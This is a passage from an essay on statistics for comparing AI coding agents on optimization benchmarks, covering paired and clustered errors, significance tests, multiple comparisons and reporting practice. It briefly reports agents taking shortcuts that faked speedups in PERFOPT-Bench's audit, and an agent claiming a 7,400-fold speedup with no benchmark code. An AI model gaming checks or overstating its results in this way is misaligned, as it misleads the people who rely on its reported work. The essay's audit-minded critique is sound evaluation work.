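With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of tasks. (Miller's worked example has the variance falling by only a third, but the formula gives a half. That would also reduce the 969 questions in the example quoted earlier to about 727.)

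### Tasks from the same repository

Both methods assume that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same software project often resemble each other, as noted in the previous section.

Miller found the same problem in reading tests that ask many questions about each passage. On one of them, DROP, the standard error was 0.44 points when calculated as if the questions were independent and 1.34 when calculated correctly. The correct figure was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H.

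The remedy is a clustered standard error. For each repository g, add up how far its tasks' gaps lie above or below the overall average, and call the sum D_g. With G repositories and N tasks,

standard error = √(D_1² + D_2² + … + D_G²) ÷ N

Suppose three tasks from one repository all have gaps 0.2 above the average, and three from another all have gaps 0.2 below it. These deviations sum to 0.6 for the first repository and −0.6 for the second, so the clustered standard error is 0.14. Treating the six tasks as independent would give 0.08.

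The formula needs many repositories to work well. GSO has only ten, and numpy and pandas supply most of its tasks, so a clustered standard error would itself be unreliable and probably too small. A simple extra check is to recalculate the gap without numpy and then without pandas. If A's lead disappears when one library is left out, the claim should be about that library. (A claim about exactly these 102 tasks needs no adjustment.)

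Such mistakes seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

### Keeping failed patches in

PERFOPT-Bench shows how leaving failures out of an average can affect a ranking. Cui and colleagues calculated each agent's geometric mean speedup over only the tasks on which it had a valid result. OpenCode with GLM-5.1 wasn't the fastest on any task, but it came first with a mean speedup of 9.9, ahead of OpenCode with GPT-5.5 at 9.2.

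GLM-5.1 had no valid result on two tasks where no agent got a speedup above 2.3. GPT-5.5 scored low on both, but had no valid result on a different task. On the nine tasks that both agents completed, the mean speedup, calculated from the published figures, was 13.7 for GPT-5.5 and 9.8 for GLM-5.1. Counting each missing result as a speedup of 1 gives means of 7.7 and 6.8. Cui and colleagues warn that the mean of 9.9 isn't directly comparable, but a reader who looks only at the column of means will pick the wrong leader.

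Budanaz and colleagues exclude failures more carefully. They compare speed only on kernels that both setups solve, and they test the difference in solve rates separately. This works as long as readers look at both results.

### Significance tests, intervals and probabilities

Budanaz and colleagues test differences in speed with a sign-flip test. If agents A and B are equally good, A's lead on a task could just as easily have been B's, so each gap is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average gap is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

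In one example, an agent solves seven kernels with and without an added tool. With the tool, three programs run twice as fast, one runs half as fast and three don't change. The average improvement is 22%. Each of the four nonzero gaps could have either sign, which gives 16 combinations. Ten of these give an average at least as far from zero, so the p-value is 10/16, or 0.63. The agent solved an eighth kernel only with the tool, with a speedup of 2. If the failure without the tool counts as a speedup of 1, the average improvement rises to 30% and the p-value falls to 0.38.

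A significance test gives a yes or no at an arbitrary cut-off. Two reasonable tests can disagree, so the choice of test should not change anyone's view of an agent. In one comparison of agent workflows in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), the bootstrap interval ran from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but a sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.056.

An interval for the size of the difference is more useful. Kalibera and Jones suggest first deciding on the smallest difference that matters. If that is 3%, two systems count as different only if the whole interval for their ratio lies below 0.97 or above 1.03. An interval entirely between those limits shows that the systems are equal for practical purposes, and any other interval is inconclusive.

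Budanaz and colleagues made 48 comparisons of agent setups and treated a ratio within a factor of 1.2 as equivalent. Speed differed significantly in 6 comparisons and was equivalent in 5, and the other 37 were inconclusive. With p-values alone, the equivalent and inconclusive results would all have been reported as "not significant".

Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval gives the probability that A is better. A Bayesian estimate does, but it needs a prior, a statement of which differences were plausible before the data came in. In PERFOPT-Bench, GPT-5.5 was 18% faster in OpenCode than in Codex over the 11 tasks that both completed, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% slower to 57% faster. On a natural-log scale, the average gap was 0.169, with a standard error of 0.127.

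Suppose we thought beforehand that two scaffolds with the same model typically differ by about 0.2 on the log scale, in either direction. The estimate then shrinks toward zero by the factor

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.127²) = 0.71

This gives a best estimate of 13%, an 87% probability that OpenCode is faster and a 59% probability that it is at least 10% faster. A company choosing a scaffold can use these numbers directly. But if we had expected typical differences of only 0.05, the best estimate would be 2% and the probability that OpenCode is faster 69%. With this few tasks the prior matters a lot, so evaluators should choose it in advance and publish the interval as well. I would make the interval the main result, since readers can combine it with their own prior.

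### Many agents, many pairs

Eight agents form 28 pairs. If all eight were identical, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average, with about an even chance of at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 28, or about 0.0018. Holm's version, described earlier for screening workloads, is slightly less strict and gives the same protection against even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the reported differences below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its position) ÷ m, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant. It suits an overview of a large leaderboard, while Holm's method is better when a single false claim would do serious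 harm.

Either correction must cover every pair that the evaluators looked at. The software library *evalci* (2026) tests all pairs by default because people are tempted to test only those with a promising gap. A single pair named before the experiment needs no correction.

In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues compared 16 agents on 32 tasks with a paired bootstrap. The interval for the difference between two agents excluded zero for 64 of the 120 pairs. If the agents were identical, this would happen by chance for about 6 pairs, so most of the 64 differences are probably real. But below the top two agents, no two neighbors in the ranking were clearly different.

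Each gap contains the luck of the attempts behind it, so resampling the tasks also captures that luck, provided it is independent from task to task. Liu and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic when they say that these intervals cover only the variation between tasks. The intervals do leave out anything that affected a whole run, such as a slow model server.

### GSO's leaderboard in April 2026

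Chen and colleagues recorded GSO scores of 41.18% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.45% for GPT-5.2 and 26.47% for Claude Opus 4.5 as of the end of April 2026. GSO has 102 tasks, so these scores correspond to 42, 28 and 27 tasks.

Second and third place therefore differ by one task, or 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. We can't tell from this result which agent is better.

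First and second place differ by 14 tasks, or 13.7 points. If the two agents' results were independent, the standard error would be

√((0.412 × 0.588 + 0.275 × 0.725) ÷ 102) = 0.066

or 6.6 points. The difference is 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.037 and an interval from about 1 to 27 points.

Pairing can make this evidence stronger or weaker, depending on how many tasks both agents solved. McNemar's exact test uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeded, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly.

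| Solved by both | Only Opus 4.6 | Only GPT-5.2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 26 | 16 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 22 | 8 | 0.016 |
| 12 | 30 | 16 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 42 | 28 | 0.12 |

Two unrelated agents would solve about 12 of the same tasks. (The exact test gives 0.054 rather than the formula's 0.037 because it is slightly more cautious.) Real agents usually share more, because some tasks are easier for all agents. In the earlier comparison, PerfAgent and OpenHands solved 13 of the same tasks, where chance alone would predict 8. The true p-value for the top two is therefore probably below 0.05, which anyone with the task-level results can check by counting the shared tasks.

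Correcting for all 28 pairs lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0018. To meet it, Opus 4.6 would need to have solved at least 26 of the 28 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. If the agents' results are treated as independent, 18 of the leaderboard's 28 pairs differ significantly without a correction, 16 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 12 with Holm. The difference between the top two agents is significant only without a correction.

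The strength of the evidence also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 102 tasks, the relevant error is the luck of the attempts. With the earlier estimate of 3.3 points per run, which comes from bug-fixing agents, the difference is 2.9 standard errors. If the claim covers optimization work in general, results on tasks from the same library may be correlated. If they are as strongly correlated as in the previous section's example, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors. So Opus 4.6 is probably better on GSO's tasks, but the leaderboard doesn't establish that it is better at optimization in general.

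### What PERFOPT-Bench's twelve tasks can support

PERFOPT-Bench checks more carefully than most benchmarks whether each speedup is real. A hidden evaluator compiles the original and the submitted program, checks the outputs and times both repeatedly. An automated screen flags suspicious results, and an expert reads the agent's code and logs.

This audit found seven shortcuts, all by three of the seven agents. Six of the speedups dropped to between 1.0 and 13.1 when Cui and colleagues reran the tasks under stricter rules. They discarded the seventh, a speedup of 110 by OpenCode with GPT-5.5. With that result counted as 1, the agent's geometric mean speedup over all twelve tasks is 7.7, whereas keeping the 110 would have made it 11.3. A single expert reviewed only the suspicious cases, so the audit could have missed a shortcut that gave a modest speedup.

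Repeated timing and audits don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks and only one attempt at each. With Opus 4.7, OpenCode led Claude Code by 12%, but the 95% interval for the ratio of their speedups, calculated from the published results, runs from 0.58 to 2.16. Most of that width comes from the one text-processing task that put OpenCode ahead. A bootstrap over tasks would omit this task from about 35% of its samples, and Claude Code would lead in most of those.

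Detecting a 20% difference would take about 42 tasks at the spread seen for GPT-5.5 in its two scaffolds, and about 256 at the spread seen for Opus 4.7.

Twelve tasks can still be enough to detect a large difference. In OpenCode, GPT-5.5 produced faster code than DeepSeek-V4 Pro on all 11 tasks that both completed, by an average factor of 3.2, with an interval from 2.0 to 5.1. Counting GPT-5.5's discarded result as a speedup of 1 lowers the factor to 2.5 and widens the interval to 1.2 to 5.0, which still excludes 1.

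Even this supports only a fairly narrow claim. The tasks are C programs with deliberately introduced performance problems, and every agent ran on one Windows computer. An expert picked the twelve tasks from about 28 candidates to cover different areas, so they aren't a random sample. Cui and colleagues' main conclusion, that no agent was best everywhere, fits the data well.

### What to report

1. The model, scaffold, versions and settings. Cui and colleagues list the exact version of each scaffold because an update could change the results.
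2. The budget for each attempt and the feedback available. When Budanaz and colleagues took away the tool that let agents score their programs, and allowed only one submission, the final programs ran at 0.88 times the speed.
3. The number of tasks, attempts and timing sessions, given separately, and how the attempts were combined. In the first version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents' scores used the median of three attempts at each task, while four agents had only one attempt. The model Hy3 scored 9.8% by this method, but its three runs averaged 11.8%.
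4. The hardware and the build settings. Liu and colleagues ran identical source code under four build and runtime settings and got speedups from 0.29 to 2.12.
5. The order of the timings, and whether the old and new programs alternated on the same machine. Without this, readers can't rule out a drift in the machine's speed.
6. The result of a null test. The unmodified programs in Accelerate Bench had measured speedups between 0.92 and 1.02, worth 0.4 points of score. A null test can also cover the agent. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), the researchers reran an unchanged agent on customer-service tasks three days later. The average difference was zero, but its interval extended about 7 points either way.
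7. The treatment of failures, including attempts that the provider stopped. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 59.4% on Accelerate Bench would have been 65.2% if Claude Sonnet 5.5's results had replaced the three interrupted attempts.
8. The result of every attempt at every task. With these, readers can pair the agents, group tasks by repository and try another scoring rule.
9. An interval for the difference between the agents, not just one for each agent's score.

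The statement of the result can then be short: "On these 102 tasks, with three attempts each, A's programs were 12% faster than B's (95% interval: 3% to 22%). A failed on 9% of attempts and B on 7%, and failures count as no change in speed."

### Reading a claim with missing facts

Most claims leave out much of this. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied performance improvements that agents and humans had proposed for public software projects. They found that 45.7% of the agents' proposals and 63.6% of the humans' had evidence that somebody had checked the improvement. Among those with evidence, 25% of the agents' and 49% of the humans' included benchmark results. One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup and supplied no benchmark code. Some people may have run tests without mentioning them.

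Some omissions are fatal whatever the size of the number:

- **The baseline.** A speedup of 10 over unoptimized code and a speedup of 10 over an expert's version are very different achievements.
- **The correctness check.** A larger speedup makes this more important, because a program that skips the work can be arbitrarily fast.
- **The number of attempts behind a best result.** Without it, the result shows only that the agent succeeded at least once.
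- **Whether both agents had the same tasks and budget.** If they didn't, the difference may have nothing to do with the agents.

Other omissions matter only when the difference is small. If a report leaves out details about memory layout or the order of timings, its measurements could be off by several percent, occasionally more. An error of that size could explain a 5% lead, but hardly a threefold lead over many tasks with properly checked outputs.

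If a leaderboard gives only the number of tasks solved, readers can still do a worst-case calculation. Pairing is least favorable when the agents have no solved tasks in common. If A solved a tasks and B solved b, the difference is then

(a − b) ÷ √(a + b)

standard errors. (If a + b exceeds the number of tasks, use the numbers of unsolved tasks.) For 42 and 28 tasks on GSO, this gives 1.7, so the claim depends on the missing overlap. For Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 42 and 4, it gives 5.6. That difference survives any pairing and the correction for 28 pairs, at least for independent tasks.

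### The cost of repeated runs

The usual objection to repeated runs is that they cost too much. One run of GLM-5.3 on the first version of Accelerate Bench used about 3 billion tokens, counting text that the model reread, and Liu and colleagues ran it and three other agents only once because of the cost. Cui and colleagues also give time and budget as their reasons for single runs. A benchmark that required five runs might cover three agents instead of sixteen, and small research groups might be unable to publish one.

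The objection is partly right, since a single attempt at each of many tasks can be a sound design, as the previous section showed. But the uncertainty should still be reported. Publishing task-level results and calculating a paired interval take almost no extra work, and timing the same patches again needs no model calls.

Evaluators can also repeat runs for only some agents, as Liu and colleagues did for two of their sixteen. If two agents have close results and the choice between them matters, it is worth running those two more times. If the budget doesn't allow that, evaluators can report that the agents are too close to separate.
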